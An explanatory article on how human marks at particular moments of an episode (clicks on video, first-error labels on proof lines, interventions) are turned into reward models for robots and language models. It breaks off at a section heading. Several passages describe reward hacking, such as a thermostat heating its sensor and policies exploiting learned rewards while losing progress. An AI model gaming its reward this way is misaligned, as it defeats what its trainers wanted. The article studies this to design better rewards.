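# Marking the critical moment: temporally localised human feedback and the rewards learned from it

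## What is the difference between marking a moment and judging an episode?

People who train a robot or a language model often have no formula for the behaviour they want, so they judge what the system does. They can judge a whole attempt, for example by saying that it worked or that one answer is better than another. They can also mark a moment within the attempt, such as the point where a robot lost its grip or the line where a proof goes wrong. Researchers in language-model training, reinforcement learning and robotics have each found ways to collect these marks and turn them into a training signal.

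### Terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a robot run, a written solution or a conversation, and it consists of a sequence of steps. At each step the system chooses an action using a rule called its policy, which is usually a trained network. The reward is a number assigned to what the system did, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward over an episode.

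Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that learns from rewards. It measures the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. After many episodes, it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm.

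The thermostat's reward fits in one line of code, but nobody can write that line for "a helpful answer" or "a careful handover". Engineers instead train a reward model, a network that learns from human labels and then gives rewards in the human's place. For chatbots, the label usually covers the whole response, and the policy receives one number for an answer that may be hundreds of words long.

Credit assignment means working out which earlier steps caused a later result. The problem is mild for the thermostat, where switching on the heater warms the room some minutes later. It is harder for a 40-line proof that ends in a wrong answer, because the answer doesn't show which line went wrong.

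Reward hacking means raising the reward a system trains on while what people wanted does not improve, or gets worse. For example, a thermostat rewarded for its sensor's reading could get full reward while the room stays cold if its heater sits right under the sensor. Designed rewards are prone to this, and Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) give it in *Uni-RLHF* as one reason to learn rewards from people instead. But a learned reward is still only a proxy for what people want, so a policy can exploit it too.

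### Comparing two episodes

The most common episode judgement is a preference. A person looks at two episodes, A and B, and picks the better one. To turn such picks into numbers, researchers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Let $R(A)$ be the total reward that the model gives to episode A. Then the probability that a person prefers A is

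$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If two episodes have equal totals, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring episode to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(R(A) - R(B))$ over all the pairs in which people chose A, which raises the chosen episode's total and lowers the rejected one's. The adjustment is small when the chosen episode already has a much higher total and large when the rejected one does. Because only the difference between totals matters, adding 10 points to every episode changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero.

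For robots and games the total is normally a sum over steps, $R(A) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. This sum creates a credit assignment problem. Suppose A contains a dropped object and loses to B. The model can lower A's total by the same amount by giving less reward to the bad grip, to the fall, or to the harmless steps in between, and the formula returns the same probability in each case. Other pairs narrow the choice down, because a grip that also appears in winning episodes is unlikely to be the cause of the loss. But this takes many comparisons, and the person who watched the drop may have known the cause at once.

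Preferences are also useful only when a person can sensibly compare the episodes. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) worked with five-minute interactions in a simulated playhouse, each with its own room, tasks and conversation. Any two interactions were too different for a preference between them to mean much, and making them alike would have required people to have the same interaction twice. The team therefore asked people to compare moments within a single episode.

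### What a mark can look like

A localised mark is a human label attached to a particular step or moment within an episode. In the DeepMind work, raters browsed a video of each episode and clicked wherever the agent had moved towards or away from its goal. For example, they gave a positive mark when the agent picked up the right object and a negative one when it dropped the object on the floor. They made about 14 marks per episode, over five million in all, and the team trained a reward model on them.

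For a written solution, the mark can be a line number. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people check mathematical solutions line by line, and for most of the data the task ended at the first wrong line. One problem in their labelling interface leads to the equation $5x = 2(3x - 7)$ on line 4. If a model then expands the right-hand side to $6x - 7$ on line 5, the first-error label is 5 and later lines get no label. Such labels train process reward models, which score each step of a solution, not only the final answer.

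Ordinary prose divides less clearly into steps, so annotators highlight passages. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), annotators were instructed to mark the shortest stretch of text that contains an error and label the type of error, such as a repetition or a fact that contradicts the source. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators highlight what they liked and disliked, and give reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked passages from left to right, and each rewrite formed a preference pair with the version before it.

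A person who takes over from a policy marks a moment, though they may not mean to label anything. The supervisor takes control or stops the policy because something is about to go wrong. In one of the driving simulations in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), the expert brakes before the learner's car hits another vehicle in a roundabout. The timing of the intervention is evidence about the driving just before it. Some robots can also ask for help, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes, but the timing of such a request is not a human mark because it reflects the robot's own estimate of novelty or risk.

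Finally, a person can state a preference between two segments and also mark the steps that explain it. In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), the annotator labels each step of both segments 1 if it mattered to the choice and 0 if it did not. Training then pushes the reward model to be sensitive to the steps labelled 1. The experiments used a program to simulate the human annotator, so they show that a learner can use such labels, but not whether people would supply good ones.

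These forms differ in what the person knows when making the mark. Someone clicking on a recording or numbering the lines of a proof can go back after seeing the end. A supervisor at the controls has to act live, and doing so changes the rest of the episode, so nobody learns whether the policy would have recovered by itself. The forms also differ in what the absence of a mark means. A first-error label on line 5 implies that lines 1 to 4 are fine, but a stretch of video without clicks may be fine or may just contain nothing the rater noticed.

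### How much information a mark carries

Marking the first error in an episode can carry more information than judging the whole episode a success or failure. A label with $n$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, and it carries that much only if all the values are equally likely. A success-or-failure label has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. On a 20-step episode, a first-error label has 21 possible values, one for each step and one for "no error", so it carries at most $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits.

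How much of the maximum information feedback provides in practice depends on how often the policy fails. If any error is equally likely to occur at each of the 20 steps, the average information per episode is as follows.

| Chance that the episode succeeds | Success or failure | First-error label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 bits | 4.4 bits |
| 50% | 1.0 bits | 3.2 bits |
| 95% | 0.3 bits | 0.5 bits |

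The gain comes entirely from incorrect solutions. Lightman and colleagues observe that on a correct solution, both kinds of label give the same information, that every step is right. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so one more "wrong" adds little to what the trainer already expected, but the location of the error still gives new information. Lightman and colleagues also argue that locating the error can take almost no extra work, because without an answer key, a person has to look for the first mistake anyway to judge whether a solution is right.

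Some current methods learn at most about one bit from each episode. John Schulman derives this limit in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) for policy gradient algorithms, which make an episode's actions more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the average. If the final reward can take $B$ distinguishable values, the update carries at most about $\log B$ bits of information about the reward function, regardless of episode length or model size. In one experiment with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, the limit was 320,000 bits for the whole of training. Schulman adds that the limit may apply only to this family of algorithms, since a system that also learned to predict its surroundings could extract more from each episode.

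The number of bits in feedback doesn't measure how relevant they are to the task. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses this to explain why reinforcement learning works with so little feedback. Predicting the next word of a text supplies far more bits, but most of them concern something nobody cares about, whereas the single bit at the end of an episode concerns exactly the task. The same reasoning counts against marks. The final bit records whether the robot delivered the cup, which is the goal. A mark records where a person thinks the delivery went wrong, so the additional 3.4 bits are useful only if that person is right.

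Suppose an annotator's mark is equally likely to land on the true error or on any of the five steps after it. Each mark then leaves six candidates, or $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits of uncertainty. Locating an error exactly among 20 steps would provide 4.3 bits, so the mark provides about 1.7. This assumes that the trainer knows how the marks scatter and allows for it. A trainer who takes the marks at face value can do worse than with no location at all, because a late first-error label treats the true error as correct and a later step as the error, while a bare "failure" label leaves every step as a possible error. A mark that is always exactly five steps late loses almost no information if the trainer knows about the delay and subtracts it, but it produces a wrong reward otherwise.

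Even a well-placed mark has a limitation that an episode judgement does not have. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team warned that people tend to judge what is easy to judge locally, and that a policy trained on such judgements may become short-sighted. It may avoid an action that raters have often marked as a step backwards, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

### A cup that slips

A robot carries a cup across a room in 20 steps. At step 12 it shifts its hold and grips the cup too loosely. Nothing visible happens at steps 13 and 14. At step 15 the cup slips. The person watching sees the slip and presses the button at step 17.

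The origin of an error is the step at which the robot makes it, in this case the loose grip at step 12. The exposure is the step at which the error first becomes visible, which is the slip at step 15. The offset is the number of steps from the origin to the mark. Here it is 5, made up of 3 steps in which the error is hidden and 2 steps of reaction time.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the origin of an error and its exposure in written reasoning. A wrong step can look plausible given everything before it, and only what follows shows that something is off. In that case, a checker who reads forward and stops at the first line that looks wrong will stop too late. The loose grip is similar, because the video might show a robot doing well up to step 14.

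The two parts of the offset have different remedies. A reviewer who can pause and rewind can remove the reaction delay and mark step 15. To get from step 15 to step 12, the reviewer has to reason backwards from the slip to the grip, which takes some understanding of how cups fall. A supervisor who takes over live can do neither, and often has other reasons to be late. Zhu and colleagues list distraction, small errors that show only once they have added up, and growing trust that the policy will correct itself. In their example, a robot drifts off its path until the expert takes control just short of a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. Likewise, a supervisor who takes over at step 17, when the cup is already falling, demonstrates how to catch it.

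The example is cleaner than most real episodes because it has a single, definite origin. In a real episode, it may be unclear whether the mistake was the loose grip at step 12 or the failure to tighten it at step 13. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how well monitors locate errors in written reasoning, found that two adjacent steps were often both defensible as the first error, and it included a second analysis that accepted any flag within one step of the label. An offset of 1 may therefore not be a mistake, though an offset of 5 is harder to justify. Marks can also fall before the origin, as when a nervous watcher presses the button at step 10 because the arm is moving fast.

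If a reward model is trained on thousands of presses like the one at step 17, does it learn to penalise loose grips, slipping cups, or whatever else tends to be in view two steps after a slip? If the marks are in the right places, does a policy trained on them have fewer ways to earn reward without doing what people wanted, or just different ones?

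## How do marks on a recording become a reward?

A mark on a recording shows when something happened and usually whether it was good or bad. Reinforcement learning needs a number for every step, so the designer has to decide what quantity the mark measures. Researchers have treated it as an immediate reward, as a long-run value and as an advantage. If the person marking the recording meant a different quantity from the one the designer chose, the system can learn to do the opposite of what that person wanted.

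### Reward, value and advantage

Suppose a robot carrying a cup comes to a closed door. It can put the cup down, open the door and complete the delivery, or it can wait until time runs out. Putting the cup down is a small setback, worth −1, and the delivery that follows is worth 3. Waiting is worth 0. The robot currently puts the cup down half the time and waits the other half.

What is the right mark for putting the cup down? As an immediate reward it is −1, because it covers that step only. As a long-run value it is the total from that step onwards, written $Q$, which is −1 + 3 = 2. An advantage measures how much better the action is than what the robot usually does in the same state $s$:

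$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions that the policy takes there. Here $V$ is half of 2 plus half of 0, so the advantage is 1. If the robot later puts the cup down nine times out of ten, $V$ rises to 1.8 and the advantage falls to 0.2.

| Reading | Right mark for putting the cup down | What the learner does with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | −1 | Adds up all the marks from here on and picks the action with the best total |
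| Long-run value | 2 | Picks the action with the highest mark and ignores later ones |
| Advantage | 1, falling to 0 as the robot forms the habit | Makes an action more likely after a positive mark and less likely after a negative one |

Suppose the person marks the act −1. A learner that treats marks as rewards adds the 3 for the delivery, gets 2, and keeps putting the cup down. A learner that treats marks as values compares −1 with 0 and waits at the door forever. A learner that treats marks as advantages keeps making the act rarer as long as the person keeps marking it −1.

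The reward reading is the closest to ordinary reinforcement learning. Pilarski and colleagues used it in 2011 to train the controller of a simulated prosthetic arm, as Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. Knox and Stone's TAMER (2008) uses the value reading. It learns to predict the person's feedback for each state and action, then picks the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future feedback, because Knox and Stone assumed the person had already taken the future into account. TAMER also corrects for the time a live trainer takes to react. MacGlashan and colleagues based COACH (2017) on the advantage reading, after observing that people tend to reward an action when it improves on the agent's recent behaviour and punish it when it is worse.

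People seem to behave more like the trainers COACH assumes than like a reward function. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, cite behavioural evidence that trainers don't typically give one-step rewards. Li and colleagues report that in several TAMER studies people gave plenty of feedback early in training and very little later. Advantages would fade in the same way, since a good action stops being better than usual once the agent has learned it. People also get tired of pressing buttons, but fatigue is probably not the whole explanation. In one experiment Knox and colleagues made the agent behave worse whenever feedback slowed, and people then gave more. Whatever the cause, the decline is a problem for a learner that treats marks as rewards, because the same good action gets 1 at the start of training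 and 0 later, and the learner may abandon it.

### What happens when the reading is wrong

Shah and colleagues studied which algorithms still work when a trainer's marks don't mean what the algorithm assumes. They considered marks that represent rewards, advantages or what they call policy feedback, where the trainer has a target policy in mind and gives 1 if the agent's action matches it and 0 otherwise.

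Their own algorithm, E-COACH, is a variant of COACH. At each step $t$ it computes the change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ that would make the chosen action more likely, and adds it to a running sum $e$ over the episode. When feedback $f$ arrives, the algorithm moves the parameters along the whole sum:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_t, a_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, \gamma^t f_{t+1}\, e_{t+1}.$$

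Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\alpha$ sets the size of the update, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Every action therefore gets credit for all the feedback that comes after it, and this works for all three kinds of mark.

If the marks are rewards, the sum of the later marks estimates $Q$, which the learner needs. If they are advantages, the later marks cancel out on average, because a policy's actions are on average as good as usual, and only the action's own mark is left. If they are policy feedback, an agent that always agrees with the trainer receives $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, and any disagreement removes a term, so the trainer's own policy gets the highest total. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges in all three cases, though the policy-gradient theory they rely on guarantees convergence only to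 a local optimum or a saddle point.

The original COACH has no $\gamma^t$ term, so it counts distant rewards in full. Shah and colleagues show why this matters with a row of five states. From the middle state, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is better only when $4 + 10\gamma > 10$, or $\gamma > 0.6$, but COACH goes left even when $\gamma$ is 0.3.

They also trained ten copies of each algorithm for 150 episodes in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. E-COACH and Q-learning, a standard algorithm designed to learn from rewards, did well with every kind of feedback. TAMER did well with policy feedback and badly with rewards, and had difficulty with advantages. It failed with rewards for the same reason as in the cup example, because it picks the action with the best immediate mark and never counts the delivery. The result for advantages is less certain, because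 MacGlashan and colleagues had found that TAMER did well with them.

The feedback in the grid came from a formula and was perfectly consistent. A real trainer might give a reward for one action and an advantage for the next. The proofs don't cover such a mixture, but they suggest that adding up later marks is a safer default than taking each mark as final.

### Comparing two moments of one episode

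TAMER and COACH learn from a person who watches live as the agent improves. Someone marking a recording sees a finished episode, often from an agent they have never watched before, so they can't easily judge whether it did better than usual. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team treated each mark as a comparison. A positive mark between two moments means the later moment is better than the earlier one, and a negative mark means it is worse. The team called this the Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model because it applies the usual formula for preferences between episodes to two times in the same episode.

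Raters were to give a positive mark when the agent completed an instruction or made progress towards completing it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant to the instruction. For "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", the examples of positive events were picking up the duck, moving into the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. The negative examples included picking up something else, wandering into another room and knocking over other objects. In conversations, raters marked each of the agent's utterances as right or wrong.

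The team's 5.1 million marks covered 364,690 episodes. Some episodes showed two people playing together and contained long stretches of good behaviour. In others, a second person took control when the agent was failing, so they contained mistakes followed by corrections. Most episodes had only one rater, and the average was 1.2, so it is rarely possible to check whether two people would have marked the same moment.

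The team used these marks to train a network to estimate a utility $U_t$, a single number for how well things are going at time $t$ given everything that has happened so far. Training uses pairs of times $t_1 < t_2$ in an episode, and the loss for each pair depends on the marks between them. The examples in the table use an episode in which the agent picks up the duck at step 5 (positive) and drops it at step 12 (negative).

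| Marks between the two times | Loss | Example pair | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only positive | $-\log \sigma(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})$ | 3 and 8 | Raises the later utility above the earlier one |
| Only negative | $-\log \sigma(U_{t_1} - U_{t_2})$ | 8 and 15 | Lowers the later utility below the earlier one |
| None | $C\,(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})^2$ | 6 and 10 | Pulls the two utilities together |
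| Both kinds | Pair left out | 3 and 15 | None |

The constant $C$ sets how strongly the method pushes the utility to stay flat over unmarked stretches. The resulting utility rises at step 5, stays level while the agent holds the duck, and falls at step 12. A pair specifies only that the rise happens somewhere between its two times, which is one reason the method can tolerate a slightly misplaced click.

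The marks don't determine whether a duck on the floor is as good as an untouched duck. No pair compares step 3 with step 15, so the answer depends on what the network has learned from other episodes. The marks also don't determine the size of a rise. Two positive marks between a pair of times have the same effect as one, and a rater can't indicate that placing the duck on the shelf matters more than entering the bedroom.

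The reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t.$$

When the rewards are added up over an episode, the intermediate utilities cancel and leave $U_T - U_0$, the final utility minus the initial one. If picking up the duck raises the utility by 2 and dropping it lowers the utility by 2, doing both gives a total reward of zero. A fixed reward for every pick-up would instead give the agent a reason to keep dropping the duck and picking it up again. The cancellation is exact only without discounting, and the team trained its agent with a discount factor of 0.96, which makes a reward 17 steps away count for about half as much as an immediate one.

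To train the agent, the team recreated the opening of a recorded episode and played back the human's instructions while the agent acted freely. This is easy to repeat, but the recorded human can't answer a clarifying question. The agent had already been trained to imitate people, and this imitation training continued alongside reinforcement learning. The team also created artificial failures for the reward model. In about a third of the training episodes, they swapped in an instruction or a reply from elsewhere, so that the agent's behaviour no longer matched the request or its words no longer fitted the conversation.

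### How well the comparison worked

People then gave the trained agent instructions in live five-minute sessions and judged the results. It succeeded 89% of the time, which the paper reports as 93% of the human level in one place and 92% in another. It did significantly better than the agent trained by imitation alone. In a separate test on 162 difficult scenarios, it also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters. On a scripted task of putting one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent.

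The team also trained an agent on hand-written rewards for six such scripted tasks. It did well on those tasks but badly when people gave it instructions, so the human marks evidently contained something the hand-written rewards lacked. The team didn't train an agent on whole-episode judgements of the same recordings, so the experiment doesn't show that marks work better than asking whether each episode succeeded, only that they can produce a useful reward.

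It does compare its method with another way of using the same marks. The alternative reward model predicted, at each step, whether a rater would leave a positive mark, a negative mark or none. During reinforcement learning, it sampled one of the three from the predicted probabilities and used 1, −1 or 0 directly as the reward. The resulting agent did better than pure imitation but significantly worse than the agent trained on changes in utility.

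The team doesn't say why. One possible reason is that the rival model has to predict the exact step at which a rater would click, though any of several neighbouring steps might be equally suitable. The random draw also adds noise to the reward, and the agent keeps the fixed reward of 1 for each predicted positive mark even if it undoes its progress. The two models differ in all of these ways at once, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each difference.

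The team's worry about short-sighted agents applies to both models, since either would penalise putting the cup down at the door if raters marked it as a mistake. The change-in-utility model can recover if a later positive mark raises the utility by more than the earlier negative mark lowered it, but raters cannot control the size of these changes. The team suggested collecting judgements over longer interactions, which would bring back the shortage of feedback that marks were supposed to fix.

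### Marking the reason for a preference

A mark can also identify which part of an episode a preference refers to. In Karalus's method, for example, a person selects the steps that mattered to the choice. These steps carry no sign, so the preference has to determine whether what happened there was good or bad.

The reward model $\hat r$ trains on the preferences as usual, with an extra loss for the selected steps. To compute it, the method measures how much the predicted reward at each step would change if the state or the action were slightly different. This is the gradient of the reward with respect to its inputs, averaged over 16 slightly perturbed copies of the segment to reduce noise. Adding up the absolute values gives one sensitivity score $\xi_t$ per step. The extra loss pushes $\xi_t$ up at the steps the person selected and down at the others:

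$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + 0.25\, L_{\text{annotation}} + 0.23\, L_{\text{sparsity}}.$$

The sparsity term keeps most of the scores small, on the assumption that people explain their choices with only a few steps.

This is an indirect way to assign credit. High sensitivity at a step means that a slightly different state or action would have earned a noticeably different reward, whether the reward there is high or low. If a person selects the moment of a loose grip, the model becomes sensitive to the grip, but it still needs preferences to learn that tighter is better.

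Karalus tested the method on three simulated bodies that learn to walk, run or hop, with 700 comparisons each and ten runs per condition. With an error-free annotator, average reward during training was higher with the extra labels on all three bodies. The gain was conclusive only for Hopper, a one-legged robot, because the confidence intervals overlapped for the other two. Policies trained with and without the labels reached the same final reward, so the benefit was faster learning. When Karalus added simulated human errors to the preferences, the labels still gave a significant improvement in some cases.

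The simulated annotator's way of choosing steps probably favoured the method. It ran a gradient-based explanation technique on a policy that had already learned the task, and selected the steps the technique rated as important. The method then trained the reward model's gradients to agree with those selections. People choose steps for other reasons, and might select the fall when the important input was the foot placement half a second earlier.

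### Marks that guide the policy without becoming a reward

Yuan and colleagues include a kind of mark in their annotation platform that gives the policy subgoals and is not used in the reward. The annotator marks the few moments that matter in a long task, such as picking up a key and opening a door. A network learns to predict, from any state, what the nearest of these moments looks like. The policy gets this prediction as its subgoal, an extra input alongside what it can observe.

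They tested this on recorded data from two mazes in which reward is rare. With the key moments added, the average score rose from 59.5 to 131.7 in the medium maze and from 97.1 to 150.6 in the large one. These are big differences, but each average comes from three runs, and in the large maze the standard deviation with key moments was 60. Key moments are also easy to mark in a maze, because anyone looking from above can see which turns lead to the exit.

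When marks are kept out of the reward, the policy isn't rewarded for reaching a wrong subgoal, an advantage that the maze results don't show. The wrong subgoal can still disrupt the policy, but the reward comes from reaching the exit.

Marks can also determine which parts of a recording the policy should copy. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robots. One takes remote control when a robot gets into trouble, and the other watches the robots and resets the scene. The robots' own attempts supply further training data, but they mix useful actions with mistakes. For example, a robot may miss a beaker twice before grasping it, and a policy that copies the whole attempt learns the misses as well as the grasp.

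The marks in HELP are progress values at chosen times. Zero stands for the starting situation, positive values for progress towards completion, and negative values for states worse than the start, such as a dropped object. The dataset has 375,172 of these values on 28,167 video records, or about 13 per record. VLAC-CUT, a vision-language model, learns from them to estimate progress and to cut a robot's attempt into pieces. It keeps the pieces in which the robot makes progress or recovers from an error, and discards those in which the robot is idle or causes a failure. The policy then imitates the remaining pieces and the recoveries that people demonstrated.

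Zhai and colleagues discard the failures because they didn't find a reliable way to use them as negative examples with their training method. So although the marks include setbacks, training never penalises the policy for them and only shows it fewer examples of setbacks.

They compared HELP with training on the human recoveries alone, starting from the same policy and using the same number of recoveries. In the second round, HELP reached 80% success at putting a beaker in a refrigerator, compared with 60% for the recoveries alone. The success rates were 90% and 60% for loading a microplate reader, and 95% and 70% for moving test tubes. Over seven such comparisons, HELP raised the success rate by 1.5 to 3 times as much as the recoveries alone did.

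It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the marks. The policy trained on recoveries alone had none of the robots' own attempts in its data, while HELP added between 100 and 334 pieces of them, so part of the gain may come from having more data. Isolating the effect of the cuts would require training on the same attempts uncut, or on all the attempts that ended in success.

VLAC-CUT is also much better at recognising progress than setbacks. Zhai and colleagues used recordings it had not trained on to measure how well it ranked real changes in each direction above everything else. It scored 96% for progress and 39% for setbacks, where 100% is perfect. Setbacks are rarer, which lowers the score, and the best competing model scored only 22% on them. Still, some of the pieces the system keeps probably contain the errors it is supposed to remove.

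### Marking setbacks and recoveries

Annotators can find it hard to assign progress values. If a cup slips while a robot is moving it from a table to a shelf, it is difficult to say whether the task is 20% or 30% complete, but the state is clearly worse than it was just before the slip. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for simpler marks.

The annotations, selected from about 100,000 raw robot recordings, identify four kinds of event. In a successful run, progress can stall, or it can fall and then recover. In a failed run, the robot can stop making progress, or lose progress and never regain it. For each event, annotators give a time interval and a reference state from before the trouble, but no percentage. For recoveries, they also give the state in which the robot has made up the loss.

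OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol annotated the recordings in two passes, and people annotated them without seeing the model's labels. A third party reviewed the disagreements. On 8,146 recordings from one source, the model and the people chose the same main category 87.56% of the time. This figure measures agreement on the kind of event, but not on when it occurred.

The reward model outputs a progress estimate $p_t$ between 0 and 1. For successful runs without trouble, the training target is simply the share of the time that has passed, so halfway through counts as 0.5. For a run with a setback and a recovery, the loss for a state during the setback is

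$$\big[\,p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\,\big]_+^2,$$

where $p_a$ is the estimate before the setback, $p_r$ the estimate after the recovery and $m$ a margin that the training rule sets. The brackets with a plus sign mean that negative values count as zero. Suppose the model gives 0.60 before the cup slips and 0.55 after the robot has picked it up again, and the margin is 0.10. Then any state with the cup on the table should score below 0.45. An estimate of 0.50 costs $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, and an estimate of 0.40 costs nothing.

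When the policy trains, the change in estimated progress is added to the ordinary reward for completing the task:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \gamma p_{t+1} - p_t.$$

This resembles the DeepMind reward, except that it is added to a task reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a term of this form to a reward doesn't change which policy is best. A wrong progress estimate can therefore slow learning down, but the task reward still determines the goal. In DeepMind's playhouse the change in utility was the whole reward, so an error in the utility could change what the agent was trying to achieve.

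Nie and colleagues also ran the comparison that the DeepMind work lacks. They continued training one reward model in several ways, then used each version to train policies on four simulated tasks. The score is a policy's average success during training, so a policy scores higher if it learns faster or ends up more successful.

| Training of the reward model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Time labels only | 19.6% |
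| Time labels and preferences between whole episodes | 19.4% |
| Time labels and marked events | 36.7% |
| Same mixture of data as with marked events, but with their loss switched off | 19.1% |

The versions with preferences and with marked events used the same additional recordings, and the last row rules out the data sampling method as the explanation. This is good evidence that marking where a setback occurs can help when an overall preference does not, at least for these four tasks and for a reward that depends on changes from one step to the next. A preference gives little information about such changes, since a failed run can contain a lot of progress and a successful one can contain a drop.

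However, the marks didn't work well by themselves. When Nie and colleagues continued training with marked events alone, the reward model satisfied 59% of the marked comparisons on held-out runs with an unrecovered setback, more than any other version. But its estimates varied by only 0.002 on average within an episode, so the reward was almost zero everywhere. Adding the time labels widened the range to 0.51 but lowered the share of comparisons satisfied to 54%. The combined model learned the direction of each change from the marks and its size from the time labels. It still got nearly half of these comparisons wrong, so a policy would have many chances to earn reward while losing progress.

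On real robots, the full system reached 60% success on three insertion tasks after 30 minutes of training, compared with 37.8% for Robometer, the strongest competing reward model, and 23.3% for the task reward alone. On three easier tasks, it reached 90%, compared with 81.7% for Robometer and 66.7% for the task reward alone. Adapting the reward model to a new task required five successful runs and five flawed ones, and a person could mark the events in the flawed runs in about one minute. Robometer and Event2Reward differ in more than their use of marks, so the simulated comparison is better evidence of the marks' effect.

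An annotator can see all of these events. Nie and colleagues only count a loss of progress when the robot visibly loses something it had achieved, such as an established grasp. In the example of the cup that slips at step 15 because of a loose grip at step 12, the marked setback would begin at step 15, and the loose grip would still count as a successful grasp. The reward falls when the cup slips, and the robot has to learn the connection to the grip by trial and error during reinforcement learning.

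## How are marked errors used to train language models?

A written solution is easier to mark than a robot recording because it is already divided into steps. Much of the work on training from first-error labels follows the conventions of PRM800K, the set of human labels that Lightman and colleagues published in 2023.

### Why labelling stops at the first error

PRM800K contains about 800,000 labels on the lines of 75,000 mathematical solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The annotators knew the correct final answer but saw no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one way of reaching it. They labelled a line positive if it was correct and moved towards the answer, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. They normally stopped labelling a solution at the first negative line.

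Suppose line 5 of the solution with the equation $5x = 2(3x-7)$ wrongly gives $5x = 6x - 7$, and line 6 concludes that $x = 7$. The correct answer is 14, so line 6 is false, but it follows from line 5. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, call the correctness of such lines ambiguous and therefore ask only for the earliest error. Anyone who labels every line has to decide whether to count line 6 as wrong, though line 5 is the first error either way. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, count such lines as wrong, as a strict competition judge would, while the grading instructions in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) count them as correct.

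Lightman and colleagues also stopped labelling at the first error because they wanted a fair comparison between step labels and whole-solution labels. Labels beyond that point would have given the step labels an even bigger advantage in information.

Because a reward model learns little from obviously bad solutions, they mostly showed annotators solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly with their latest reward model. Only 14% of the labelled solutions end in the correct answer, but 73% of the labelled lines are correct, because several good lines usually come before the first bad one. In a separate experiment, where a network replaced the annotators, choosing solutions in a similar way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

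### The probability of each possible first error

Let $r_t$ be the probability, according to the process reward model, that step $t$ is correct given the problem and everything up to that step. In a solution with $T$ steps, the first error can be at any of the $T$ steps, or there can be no error. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write the training objective as a likelihood over these $T+1$ possibilities:

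$$P(\text{first error at } j) = (1 - r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t, \qquad P(\text{no error}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

The first error is at step 3 only if steps 1 and 2 are correct and step 3 is wrong, which has probability $r_1 r_2 (1-r_3)$, where $r_i$ is the model's score for step $i$. For example, if the model scores five steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, the probability of a first error is 10% at step 1, 9% at step 2, 65% at step 3, 5% at step 4 and 2% at step 5, with a 9% probability of no error.

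Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the human label. For a first error at step $j$, this is

$$L = -\log(1 - r_j) - \sum_{t<j} \log r_t.$$

If the annotator names step 3, the loss is about 0.43, and training raises the scores of steps 1 and 2 and lowers the score of step 3. Steps 4 and 5 don't appear in the formula, so the label doesn't raise or lower their scores. If the annotator finds no error, the loss is about 2.4 and training raises all five scores.

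If the annotator had reported only that the solution was wrong, the corresponding loss would be $-\log(1 - r_1 r_2 r_3 r_4 r_5)$. Lowering any of the five scores would reduce this loss, so the label would not identify which step was wrong. An accurate first-error label removes this credit assignment problem, which preferences between episodes also have.

### Turning step scores into one score

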